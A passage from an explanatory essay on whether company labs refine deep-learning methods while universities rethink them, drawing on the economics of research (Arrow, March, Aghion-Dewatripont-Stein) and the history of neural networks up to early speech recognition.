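# Industry and academia in deep learning: who refines existing methods and who rethinks them

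## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind today's chatbots, image recognition and machine translation. It uses neural networks with many layers, whose internal numbers are adjusted by training on data. Companies do part of the research, and universities and public or non-profit institutes do the rest. A common view is that company laboratories are better at improving a known approach step by step, while universities are better at replacing it.

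*What should the roles of academia and industry be*, a chapter in the 2021 report of AI100, a long-running Stanford study, describes an older and broader version of this view, in which academics did basic research and teaching while industry did applied research and development. The study's panel judged that this split had eroded in AI. Scholars disagree about what remains of it. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, cite some who hold that academia contributes more of the novel ideas while industry adopts and refines them, and others who think industry researchers are more likely to drive new AI technologies. Zhao and colleagues also fault earlier studies for limited data and inconsistent measures of novelty, so the claim's terms need to be defined before it can be tested.

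### Networks, training and benchmarks

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a "weight", adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. If the input is a photograph, the bottom layer receives the pixel values and the top layer produces a score for each possible label, such as house, car, person or pet. The weights determine which label scores highest. In a *Nature* review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) liken the weights to knobs and note that a typical system may have hundreds of millions of them.

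A program adjusts the network's weights automatically. At the start of training, the network's scores are useless. The program feeds in a few labelled examples and computes the error, which is the distance between the scores and the correct answers. For each weight, it works out how much a tiny increase would raise or lower the error, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with the next few examples until the average error stops falling. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. The "gradient" is the list of effects, one per weight, and "stochastic" refers to the noise from using only a few examples at a time.

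All this takes a great deal of arithmetic, and "compute" is the usual word for the computing power involved. Epoch, a research organisation that keeps a database of notable AI systems, has a rule of thumb for ordinary networks:

training compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

The 2 counts one multiplication and one addition for each connection. The 3 covers producing the output and working out the adjustments, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as producing the output. A network with a million connections, trained for ten passes on a million images, would need about 60 trillion operations, which is tiny by current standards. Doubling both the size of the network and the amount of data quadruples the number of operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs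 hundreds of millions of dollars.

After training, researchers try the network on a test set, which contains examples not used in training. A network that had only memorised its training images would do badly on it. A benchmark is a task, dataset and scoring rule that many groups share. In ImageNet, the best-known benchmark in image recognition, a system must choose the right label for each image from a thousand options, and its score is the share of images it gets wrong. The best published score at a given date is the state of the art. Benchmarks make progress in deep learning unusually easy to measure, because laboratories can compare their methods without being in contact, and anyone can plot the best scores year by year.

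The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. Braun (2012), in *Is Machine Learning Losing Impact?*, summarised a similar argument by the researcher Kiri Wagstaff that the field had become self-referential, working on benchmarks whose connection to real problems people had long forgotten. Benchmarks are also limited as a way to compare industry with academia, because they measure improvement on problems that have already been defined. A method designed for a different problem may have no score at all, so benchmark records are much better suited to tracking the refinement of existing methods than the rethinking of them.

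### Refining an approach and replacing it

Iterative refinement, which some writers call depth search, means improving an accepted approach through many successive changes, each measured against the last. Suppose a team has an image network that mislabels 20% of the pictures set aside for checking. The team halves the setting that controls how far each weight moves at each training step, trains again and gets 19%, so it keeps the change. Next it varies the number of examples per step, then the length of training. The team never questions the approach itself. Each trial shows clearly whether the change helped, the small gains add up, and a team with more computers can run more trials at once.

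Fundamental rethinking means replacing the accepted approach, or the way the problem is posed, with a different one. The standard example is the move from hand-designed to learned features. LeCun and colleagues describe how, for decades, engineers wrote a "feature extractor", a program that turned raw pixels into a short list of measurements they believed to be informative. A simple classifier then took a weighted sum of those measurements and compared it with a threshold. Most of the difficulty lay in the extractor, which had to ignore large differences that did not matter (two photographs of Samoyed dogs in different poses) and preserve small ones that did (a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose). In deep learning, the network learns the features during training instead. Its lower layers come to respond to edges, its middle layers to arrangements of edges, and its upper layers to parts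 of objects. Researchers no longer design the features themselves, a change that no amount of tuning the old extractor would have produced.

Refinement and rethinking are not always this easy to tell apart, and the size of a change does not settle which it is. Replacing a network's activation function with the rectified linear function, which sets negative values to zero, takes one line of code. Yet *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) counts it among the advances that made deep networks easy to train without a preliminary stage that earlier successes had relied on. The answer also depends on whose approach is being considered. The paper describes the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition as basically a design that LeCun's group had been developing for years. It was a refinement for neural-network researchers, but it replaced the hand-engineered methods that computer-vision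 researchers had been using. Anyone who calls work a rethinking therefore has to say which community had to change its approach.

### Who counts as industry and who as academia

Industry here means for-profit companies and their research laboratories, including research start-ups. Academia means universities and public or non-profit research institutes. Most researchers clearly belong to one or the other, but some of the most prominent do not. In the 2015 *Nature* review, LeCun listed both Facebook and New York University, and Hinton listed both Google and the University of Toronto, while Bengio listed only a university.

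Student interns raise a similar problem. A doctoral student who spends a few months at a company may write a paper there on an idea from the thesis, or may bring an idea from the company back to the university, so the affiliations on a paper are poor evidence of where its idea arose. Non-profit laboratories such as the Allen Institute for AI build large models much as companies do. The definition above places them in academia, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey of the field, gives them their own category. A research start-up that professors founded last year may work just like a university group, except that it has investors. It still counts as industry, so a replacement that came out of it would be evidence against the common view.

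Published studies handle mixed cases by rule, and the rules differ. Take a paper with nine company authors and one professor.

- Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, sort papers into exclusively academic, exclusively industry and mixed teams, so this one is mixed.
- Epoch requires at least 30% of the authors from each side before it records a collaboration, so this one belongs to industry.
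- A fractional count gives each author a tenth of the paper, so industry gets 0.9 of it and academia 0.1.

The choice of counting method can change the totals a good deal. AI100 cites a fractional count in which industry contributed 21% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. A chart in the same chapter shows that nearly a third of papers at flagship conferences of that kind include an author from a Fortune Global 500 company. The second figure is larger, even though it covers a narrower set of firms, because a single author is enough for a paper to count.

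A test also needs a rule for classifying people with both academic and industry affiliations. In a closer look at mixed teams, Liang and colleagues classed papers by their first and last authors, and treated a lead author with both kinds of affiliation as academic. This applied to 1,277 of 29,131 cases, about 4%, and excluding them did not change the results. No such rule accounts for researchers' earlier careers, though. Liang and colleagues point out that scientists who first trained in academia do most industry research, and that what they brought with them cannot be measured from citation data.

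### Braun's "explore or build"

Mikio Braun drew the contrast early, in a short blog essay of July 2012, just before deep learning took over computer vision. He was a machine-learning researcher who also co-founded a data-analysis company called streamdrill, according to Gradient Flow's *Building big data systems in academia and industry*. O'Reilly's *Practical machine learning techniques for building intelligent applications* reports that he later left academia for the retailer Zalando, which makes him one of the people who are hard to place on either side.

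Braun argued in *Academia vs. Industry* that the two sectors have different "cost functions", the term for the quantity a training procedure tries to reduce. Scientists get credit for novelty and for advancing the state of the art, and much less for solving a relevant problem, so they try to cover as much ground as possible. Braun compared this to gradient descent run uphill, with a filter that rejects any step too close to existing work. Companies have to make money, which requires building something. He summarized the difference as "academia explores, industry builds", but allowed that companies also have research units whose job is to explore, and said in the comments that he was simplifying a lot.

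Braun contrasts exploring with making a product, not with improving a method, so his view differs from the one examined here, though people sometimes treat them as the same. He put advancing the state of the art on the academic side, next to novelty. One reader suggested that companies screen out marginal improvements because adopting a new method takes resources, whereas academics can publish any gain over the benchmark. Braun largely agreed, replying that in industry, having something that works matters much more than a few extra percentage points. If that were still true, universities would be doing the step-by-step refinement. The essay therefore gives some support to the idea that academics explore, but it doesn't support the idea that companies refine existing methods.

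### Three claims, and what would count against them

The common view bundles together three claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

One claim is that industry leads in improving an approach once the field has accepted it. If so, company laboratories should produce most of the later records on the relevant benchmarks and most of the improved versions that other researchers adopt. A run of such improvements coming mainly from universities would be evidence against the claim. So would a company lead that was just as large before the field accepted the approach, since that would suggest a general advantage rather than a particular talent for refinement.

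The claim could also mean that academia more often originates the methods that replace existing ones. To test this, researchers would need to list replacements before checking where they came from. They would also need to settle on one meaning of "originate", because the first person to suggest an idea, the first to make it work and the first to convince the field may have had different employers. If most of the listed replacements originated in companies, that would be evidence against the claim. Cases chosen because they are famous are weak evidence either way, since they leave out attempted replacements that failed.

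The remaining claim is that particular features of industry and academia cause both patterns. One of three common explanations concerns control rights, the authority to decide which project a scientist works on and by what method.

| Proposed cause | How it would work | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control rights | A manager can keep a team on one line of work; an academic can abandon it | Company scientists who choose their own projects do the same kind of work as colleagues who take assignments |
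| Compute | Refinement takes many large training runs, so researchers who cannot afford them look elsewhere | Industry's lead is just as large on benchmarks that need little compute |
| Incentives | Companies reward better products; universities reward original publications | Researchers whose rewards change, with employer and equipment unchanged, go on working as before |

The sectors may instead differ because people who enjoy open-ended problems prefer universities. If so, moving a researcher from one sector to the other would change little. Comparing sector averages cannot separate this explanation from the causes in the table. Following the same people as they change jobs comes closer, but people choose when to move, and may do so because their interests have already changed.

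### Totals and rates

"Academia more often originates the replacement" could mean that more replacements come from academia in total, or that an individual academic or academic paper is more likely to produce one than its industry counterpart. These readings differ greatly because universities publish far more than companies. Stanford HAI reports that universities produced 68.1% of AI publications with a known affiliation in 2024, compared with 11.5% from industry, 12.4% from government institutions and 4.6% from non-profits.

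Suppose that one paper in every ten thousand replaces an accepted approach, wherever its authors work. Out of 100,000 papers, universities would then produce about seven replacements and companies about one, even though university papers were no more likely to contain one. Even if company papers were three times as likely to contain a replacement, universities would still be ahead by two to one. The total is the right figure for judging where the field's new approaches come from and what the field would lose if university research shrank. But the common view is that a university is a better place to rethink a method, and testing that requires comparing the share of each group's papers that contain a replacement.

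Rates can also mislead, because the denominator depends partly on what firms choose to publish. Zhao and colleagues note that firms have a reason to withhold novel results, which is to protect a competitive advantage. A company that published its routine improvements and kept its most original work secret would have a low rate of rethinking per paper, however much rethinking it did. Counting per researcher avoids this distortion in the denominator, but the numerator still omits the unpublished work.

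## Why firms might refine and universities rethink: economic and organisational theory

Long before any company had a deep-learning laboratory, economists asked what kinds of research companies would pay for. Richard Nelson gave an early answer in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959). He argued that basic research mostly helps later inventors, often many of them, and that nobody can say in advance which ones. A company that pays for such research will therefore see much of the benefit go to others.

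### Discoveries that a firm cannot keep

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained the reasons more fully. Research is risky, and a company can insure itself only in part, by running many small projects at once. Research produces information, which is hard to sell because a buyer cannot judge its worth before seeing it and need not pay afterwards. Once anyone uses the information, others can also learn it. Arrow imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. To collect the discovery's full value, its owner would have to charge everyone who relied on that property, any inventor who went on to test chemically similar metals, and everyone who gained from that inventor's findings. No workable patent law could make this possible. Arrow concluded that free enterprise underinvests in research, most of all in basic research, which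 serves only as an input to other research.

The same paper gives a reason to expect small improvements more often than large ones. Suppose a product costs 10 to make and competition keeps its price at 10. An inventor who cuts the cost to 9 can charge producers a royalty of 1 per unit, which leaves the price at 10 and gives the inventor the whole saving. An inventor who cuts the cost to 2 may do best by letting the price fall to 7 to attract more customers. The royalty is then 5 per unit, and buyers keep the other 3 of the saving. Arrow tentatively called this a bias against major inventions.

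Arrow also showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an outside inventor would, since the new profits partly replace old ones. This result can't explain why dominant firms would prefer refinement, because in Arrow's formulas the outsider's proportional advantage is largest for the smallest improvements.

Companies have done more basic research than the theory would suggest. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, found that some American firms began doing it in the 1920s and 1930s because inventions increasingly relied on science and American universities lagged behind Europe's. This suggests that the division of labour depends partly on how good the universities are. The economist Nathan Rosenberg also argued that taking part in a research community may be the best way for a firm to keep up with it, according to AcaWiki's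 summary, *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson stood by most of the 1959 paper but admitted he had separated basic research too sharply from practical problems. The history of the transistor changed his mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories, a company laboratory, built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. The puzzle led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel Prize. Nelson puts computer science among the fields where researchers pursue deep understanding with practical uses in mind. In such a field, a firm may have good reason to pay for fundamental work.

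*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) points out that Arrow's argument shows that basic research needs a subsidy. The argument is less clear about why the money should go to a university, when a government could pay a company to do the same work.

### Why refinement crowds out search

An explanation from organisation theory doesn't depend on who owns the results. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the refinement of known ones. An organisation needs both, but they compete for the same people and money. Refinement produces gains sooner and more reliably, and it's easier to see which change produced each gain, so an organisation that learns from experience will drift towards refinement.

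The drift reinforces itself. A team that has spent five years tuning one method might get 90% accuracy from it, but only 80% from a better method it has just picked up. So the team sticks with the old method, gets more practice with it, and finds the gap even wider a year later. March argued that growing skill in an inferior activity can shut out a superior one.

Nothing in March's argument is specific to companies. It supports the common view that firms refine and universities rethink only if companies need their returns sooner than universities do. That is plausible for a company laboratory whose budget depends on next year's product, but less obvious when academics need a publishable gain on a benchmark before their next job application.

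March also simulated an organisation on a computer. Its fifty members began with random beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts, and its official view began blank. In each round, members adopted the official view on some points, while the official view moved towards the majority opinion of the better-informed members. Eventually everybody held the same beliefs, some of them false. The official view ended up most accurate when members were slow to conform, because the organisation could learn only from people who disagreed with it. When members conformed quickly, a moderate turnover of staff made the official view more accurate, even though the recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced.

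University departments take in new doctoral students every year, which might keep unorthodox ideas alive. But students can adopt an adviser's views quickly, and companies also hire new people. The simulation identifies conditions that favour exploration but does not link them to either sector.

March's final model, by contrast, suggests that competition can encourage risk-taking. If an organisation has one rival, the better average performer is more likely to win. With many rivals and a prize only for first place, the spread of possible results matters more, because the winner will have had an exceptionally good result. Organisations with weaker averages then have reason to gamble, so a start-up far behind the leading laboratories might rationally bet on an entirely different method. March added that several independent projects can beat one coordinated effort to first place, despite a lower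 average. That favours a scattered university system over a single large company, though perhaps not over many independent start-ups.

March's 1991 paper has become a standard reference in management research. In *Revisiting James March (1991)*, Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2018) analysed 3,949 articles that cite March's paper and cautioned against generalising across contexts.

### Paying scientists to give up control

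Aghion and colleagues offer a reason for universities, based on control rights, that would hold even if inventors could patent everything. In their model, research proceeds in stages, and only success at the last stage produces something to sell. At each stage, a scientist can follow a "practical" strategy, which moves the current idea to the next stage with probability p, or an "alternative" strategy, which the scientist might prefer but which contributes nothing to the current line of research.

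Scientists find out which strategy they prefer only after studying the idea. With probability α they prefer the practical one. Doing the work they like less reduces their satisfaction by z. Their pay in another profession would be w.

A university leaves the choice to the scientist. It therefore has to pay only w, but its chance of progress is αp, because the scientist works on the practical strategy only some of the time. A firm can compel the practical strategy, for instance by buying laboratory equipment that suits nothing else, so its chance of progress is p. Scientists know this when they take the job and ask for compensation. With probability 1 − α they will end up doing work they like less, at a cost of z, so the firm must pay w + (1 − α)z. The expected payoffs from a stage are:

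firm = p × value of success − w − (1 − α)z

academia = αp × value of success − w

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (1 − α)(p × value of success − z). A stage is therefore better done in a firm exactly when p times the value of success exceeds z. The probability α does not affect this condition, because the firm's authority makes a difference, and requires compensation, only when the scientist would have chosen otherwise.

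For example, a research line might have two stages, with w = 50, z = 200, α = 0.5, p = 0.25 and a final product worth 2,800. The firm's wage is then 50 + 0.5 × 200 = 150. The calculation starts with stage two because the value of finishing stage one is the value of being able to begin stage two.

| | Firm | Academia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wage | 150 | 50 |
| Chance of success | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Stage two | 0.25 × 2,800 − 150 = 550 | 0.125 × 2,800 − 50 = 300 |
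| Stage one | 0.25 × 550 − 150 = −12.5 | 0.125 × 550 − 50 = 18.75 |

At stage two, p times the value of success is 700, well above 200, so the firm does better. At stage one it is 137.5, below 200, so academia does better. A firm that ran both stages would lose 12.5 on the whole line. So would a university, because its second stage would be worth only 300. The line is worth starting only if a university begins it and a firm takes over.

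Aghion and colleagues prove that it is never best for academia to take over a line of research from a firm, however long the line is and even when the chance of success differs from stage to stage. They also show that a long enough line will always lose money if firms run every stage.

A more valuable final product justifies an earlier handover from academia to firms. In the example, a firm becomes the better place for stage one once the product is worth more than 3,800. Between 3,000 and 3,800, a firm would profit from stage one but academia would produce more net value, so firms may take over too early. The harm can be considerable if each stage can employ several scientists. Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with eight stages and academic wages set at zero. The best arrangement keeps the first three stages in academia and gives a 7.8% chance of a finished product. If firms take over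 after one stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because their higher wages lead them to hire too few people for the early work.

This theory depends on scientists accepting lower pay in return for freedom. As their main evidence, Aghion and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Scott Stern of biologists who held several job offers at once. Stern compared offers made to the same person, which removes differences in ability. Jobs that allowed scientists to pursue their own research, or encouraged them to publish it, paid roughly 20–30% less. Aghion and colleagues think this understates the effect, because the comparison leaves out scientists who would not join a firm at any salary. If they are right, part of any difference between the sectors comes from who chooses to work in each.

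### Branching into a new line

In the version of the model described so far, academics do early-stage work because they cost less to employ. Their freedom only hurts the project, since the alternative strategy yields nothing. This does not imply that universities rethink methods. A "stage" in the model also measures distance from a product, and a radically new method could be quite close to one.

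The extension that Aghion and colleagues call "branching" comes closer to the claim. In it, a scientist who abandons the practical strategy may have a revolutionary idea that starts new lines of research. Suppose a firm owns an idea with two possible uses, an applied project two stages from a product and a more basic one five stages away. The basic project could be the more valuable of the two at academic wages but lose money at the firm's wages, as stage one does in the worked example. The firm would then put everyone on the applied project, even though it could manage both.

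The condition for handing a stage to a firm is now stricter, because the probability p times the value of success must exceed z plus the expected value of the new lines that a free scientist would have opened. In the worked example, p times the value of success at stage two exceeds z by 500. Academia would be the better choice for that stage only if a scientist pursuing the alternative strategy opened new lines worth more than 500 on average. If each were like the original line, worth 18.75 at the outset, that would take about 27 of them. A small chance of a breakthrough is thus a weak argument for leaving scientists free when a large payoff is near. The argument is stronger at stages where the firm's advantage is small.

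One testable prediction of the extension is that an idea should lead to more varied later work if it stays in academia than if a firm owns it. As suggestive evidence, Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Steven Kaplan and co-authors in which only one of 49 venture-backed companies changed its core line of business, but they concede that this is hardly a sharp test.

### A test in mouse genetics

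Aghion and Dewatripont later looked for better evidence with the economists Julian Kolev, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion et al., 2010) followed what happened after biologists learned to engineer mice for research. "Knock-out" mice, which Mario Capecchi developed at the University of Utah, have a particular gene turned off. "Cre-lox" mice, from the chemical company DuPont, let researchers switch a gene on in chosen types of cell. Both methods suited open-ended biology as well as drug development, so firms and universities had the same opportunity.

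The private and public sectors responded differently. Private patenting that used Knock-out mice rose sharply and then fell rapidly after 2002, which Aghion et al. call a "gold rush". With Cre-lox mice, too, private patenting peaked higher than public patenting (patents from universities, government and non-profit bodies) and then fell faster. Public-sector publications stayed high throughout. This fits the model, in which firms take up projects close to a product and leave when those run out, while academics start longer lines of research.

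Some of the fall may be due to missing data, because the patent database covers only patents granted by December 2009 and omits recent applications that were still pending. The same gap would affect public patents, yet they declined more slowly. A more serious weakness of the comparison is that firms published almost nothing about these mice, so although publications can show that academics kept exploring, we can't tell from them what firms explored in private.

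A change in access provided a cleaner experiment. Until 1998, DuPont required users of Cre-lox mice to report their progress every year, limited informal exchange of the mice between academics, and claimed a share of revenue from any commercial application. In July 1998 it agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to drop these terms for academic researchers. A non-profit repository, the Jackson Laboratory, could then supply the mice under a simple licence. Access to Knock-out mice, which had always been freely available, did not change, so they could serve as a comparison group.

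The economists counted later papers citing the articles that first described each mouse. Annual public-sector citations to the Cre-lox articles rose by 47% relative to the comparison group. Wider access mainly brought in new topics. Citations from papers with subject keywords new to that mouse rose by about 40%, though with a wide margin of error, while citations from papers with familiar keywords fell by an estimated 12%, which could easily be chance.

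Only 28 articles described Cre-lox mice, but a wider comparison found an effect in the same direction. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) also included the "Oncomouse", a cancer-prone mouse that DuPont opened up to researchers in 1999. According to the lecture slides in Aghion (2016), *Économie de la science*, citations to the two kinds of mouse together rose by 30%. The increase was 38% among laboratory heads who had not cited the mouse before, and a statistically uncertain 14% among those who had. Another estimate on the slides, which allowed for a separate trend in the affected mice, put the initial jump at only about 15%, with faster growth afterwards.

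The agreements applied only to academics, and Murray and colleagues say they make no prediction about the balance between public and private research. They found that free scientists spread into new topics when an obstacle disappears. They did not observe what company scientists would have done with the same access.

The effect of a fixed entry cost is the part most likely to carry over to deep learning. A laboratory that already holds a licence can go on using it for familiar work, but an outsider with an odd idea must pay the same price for an experiment that will probably fail, and so tends to stay away. The price of a large training run could deter people in much the same way. But DuPont's terms were a legal barrier that an agreement could remove at almost no cost, whereas somebody has to pay for chips and electricity. Drug firms also published little, while companies write a good deal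 of the deep-learning literature. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 1,425 papers on large general-purpose models to industry and 4,851 to academia. The industry papers let outsiders see at least some of what company scientists explore.

### Adding the price of computing

Wages are the only cost in the basic model, an assumption that fits theoretical work better than deep learning. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats AI research as a combination of research compute and human labour. Adding compute to the worked example changes some of its conclusions.

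Suppose each stage needs equipment that costs a firm and a university the same amount.

| Equipment cost per stage | Stage two: firm | Stage two: academia | Stage one: firm | Stage one: academia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 550 | 300 | −12.5 | 18.75 |
| 10 | 540 | 290 | −25 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 530 | 280 | −37.5 | −3.75 |

The extra equipment cost doesn't change whether a university or a firm is the better place for each stage, because both pay it. But early work has the thinnest margin, so it is the first to become unprofitable as the cost rises. Once equipment costs more than about 17 per stage, stage one loses money in both places and nobody starts the line of research.

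Suppose that equipment costs 20 per stage and only firms can raise the money. With a final value of 2,800, a firm would lose 37.5 on stage one, so the early work does not happen. With a final value of 3,600, stage two is worth 730 to a firm and stage one is worth 12.5, so a firm will do both. The firm then originates the idea, even though the balance of wages and control favours the university, which would have made 21.25 on stage one with the same equipment.

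If only stage two needs the costly equipment, the original division of labour still works. A university can run stage one, at a gain of 16.25, and the firm finishes the job. In deep learning, universities can therefore go on originating methods for companies to scale up if a small network is enough to show that an idea is promising. But if the advantage appears only in very large networks, the freedom to choose a method is of little use to researchers who can't run networks of that size. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes this as formal academic freedom alongside a "material inability to investigate" the systems.

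In the model, a higher final value moves the handover to an earlier stage. As deep learning products became more lucrative, companies should therefore have moved into more fundamental work, even if nothing about universities had changed. The theory doesn't imply a fixed division between the sectors, so the division may differ now from when neural networks had few customers.

### Free scientists in firms, directed scientists in universities

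In the model, the firm always tells its scientists what to work on, but real firms often don't. Aghion and colleagues mention 3M and Google, which let some employees spend a day a week on their own interests. IBM gives its most accomplished scientists, the IBM Fellows, time and resources for research of their own choosing, according to *National Jewels*, a history of commercial laboratories.

To allow for such cases, the economists separate formal authority from real authority. A manager always has the right to direct a scientist but must first put effort into learning which strategy is better for the project. A manager who hasn't done so leaves the scientist alone. The gain from being informed is (1 − α)p times the value of success, which in the worked example is about 69 at stage one and 350 at stage two. Managers should therefore interfere little with early research and much more as it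 gets closer to a product. A company laboratory that once ran like a university department could become more directed without any change in official policy.

A firm can't make a binding promise of freedom to its researchers. Its managers agree on a salary first and decide later how closely to supervise, so they keep such a promise only while it suits them. *National Jewels* reports that corporate support for basic science "waxes and wanes", partly because accountants usually class research as a cost. On this account, companies can fundamentally rethink methods but are unlikely to support such work reliably for a decade or more.

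In a university, the binding promise is tenure, as the economist Andreu Mas-Colell described it in *Comments on Aghion-Dewatripont-Stein* (2005), his notes on an early version of the model. He added that tenure also allows shirking, and that in Europe the greater worry might be ideas leaving universities too late. But tenure covers only senior academics. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who do much of the experimental work in deep learning, usually depend on a supervisor and a grant, and either can determine what they work on.

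Even tenured academics respond to rewards. Aghion and colleagues show that mild incentives can improve academic research by steering scientists who only slightly dislike the practical strategy towards it. They leave open whether rewards for citations direct people to useful problems or create fads. If academics in deep learning mostly chase the same benchmark scores as everyone else, they have the legal right to explore but little reason to use it. Comparing employers would then miss how much choice researchers have in practice, which is what the theory is about. A company scientist who chooses their own projects and has several years of funding is closer to the model's academic than a doctoral student bound by the terms of a supervisor's grant is.

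## How deep learning was developed and adopted, 2006 to 2015

The rise of deep learning only partly fits the common view that universities rethink methods and companies refine them. A few university groups kept working on neural networks while most of their field ignored them, and company laboratories made many of the improvements once the networks began to outperform other methods. But a company laboratory had built a successful image-reading network two decades earlier, and most of the sceptics, as well as most of the believers, worked at universities.

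### Why most researchers gave up on neural networks

Neural networks had already gone out of fashion twice. Researchers first took them up in the 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. *Neural Net Worth*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that neural networks were in disrepute by the time Geoffrey Hinton began graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972. Interest returned in the 1980s with backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the error, working back from the output one layer at a time.

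Backpropagation worked on shallow networks but had trouble with deep ones, partly because the error signal tends to shrink as it passes back through the layers. If every layer passed on half of it, a layer ten steps from the output would receive about a thousandth of the original signal and would hardly learn. Many researchers concluded that nobody could train a deep network from random starting weights. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) later changed researchers' minds. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton call the earlier conclusion incorrect. Deep networks had needed far more labelled data and computing power than anyone had in the 1980s.

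Researchers also had theoretical worries about neural networks. Gradient descent could stop at a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves even though a much better one exists elsewhere. A network with millions of weights might also memorise its training examples. Rival methods had fewer of these problems and often gave better results. In Communications of the ACM, a computer-vision researcher who had been a sceptic recalled people joking that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chance of acceptance at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS).

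Some of the hostility to neural networks was about what counted as an explanation. Around the time of the 2012 breakthrough, the leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, the stated reason was that the paper used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most computer-vision researchers believed that a good system had to come from a detailed understanding of the task.

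But prejudice was only part of the reason for the neglect. The former sceptic points out that the remaining enthusiasts put much of their effort into learning from unlabelled data, which brought little success on the benchmarks the field cared about. Given the evidence available in 2005, a young researcher had good reason to work on something else.

### An early lead at Bell Labs

AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, was a convolutional network. Much of the early work on this design took place at a company. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, LeCun spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton, who moved to Toronto in 1987. LeCun then joined Bell Laboratories, the research arm of telephone company AT&T.

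Kunihiko Fukushima had earlier proposed a network modelled on the visual cortex, in which layers that detect features alternate with layers that blur their exact position. LeCun's group trained the weights of such a network with backpropagation. In an ordinary layer, every unit has its own weight for every pixel. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes input from one small patch, and all the units that detect the same feature share a single set of weights. For an image 28 pixels square, a grid of 576 units that each cover a patch 5 pixels square needs 25 weights, while an ordinary layer with the same number of units would need 451,584. With so few weights to learn, the network was small enough for the computers of the time.

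*Neuron Makers* dates the essentials of the design to 1989. AT&T, and later NCR, sold the resulting cheque-reading technology to banks.

This episode counts against any strict version of the claim that rethinking belongs to universities. It fits better with the economic model of Aghion and colleagues, in which firms do well at stages close to a product. Reading handwritten digits on cheques was close to a product, whereas recognising a dog in a photograph still needed faster computers and a much larger collection of labelled images. Most of the people who kept working on convolutional networks over the next twenty years were university researchers.

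### Who persisted, and who paid

The former sceptic names four "true believers" who carried on through the 1990s and 2000s: Yoshua Bengio, Hinton, LeCun and Jürgen Schmidhuber. By the mid-2000s all four had academic posts. This roughly fits the control-rights explanation, since no manager could move them to a more promising project. They still needed money for students and equipment.

Some of the funding came from CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which is itself funded by governments, foundations, companies and individuals. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, writes that CIFAR made Hinton a fellow in 1987 and supported his work alongside Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. In 2004 Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others successfully proposed a new CIFAR programme, Neural Computation and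 Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. Its stated aim was to learn how the brain interprets visual information and to build machines that learn in similar ways. LeCun was an early member. A summer school with 28 students followed in 2005.

Sandusky was writing for CIFAR, which has a stake in the story, and the article gives no funding amounts. It does show that the programme paid for a community, with meetings and a supply of trained students, without requiring a product or a benchmark record. Hinton also had other funding, so it isn't clear that the work would have stopped without CIFAR.

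In 2006 Hinton's group published a new way to train deep networks, called pre-training. The program first trains one layer, without labels, to capture regularities in the data. It then uses that layer's outputs as data for a second layer, and so on up the network. Finally, it trains the whole network on labelled examples with backpropagation, which needs to make only small adjustments because the weights are already sensible. Within a few years researchers found that carefully scaling random starting weights worked nearly as well if they had enough labelled data. Pre-training therefore turned out to be largely dispensable, but it had revived deep learning by giving people a reason to try deep networks again.

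### Replacing one part of a speech recogniser

Deep learning's first big practical success was in speech recognition. A speech recogniser of the 2000s cut a recording into short slices called frames and summarised each as a list of numbers, using a method engineers had designed to discard irrelevant detail. A "hidden Markov model" treated speech as a sequence of states, each a fragment of a speech sound, and was used to find the sequence that best explained the frames. This search relied on a "Gaussian mixture model" to score how well each frame fitted each state. The mixture model described the typical frames for a state as a set of overlapping bell-shaped distributions. A separate language model gave higher scores to likely sequences of words.

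Researchers had spent decades refining speech recognition systems that used Gaussian mixtures. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) date the field's biggest single advance to nearly forty years earlier and write that Gaussian mixtures were so successful that any new method struggled to beat them.

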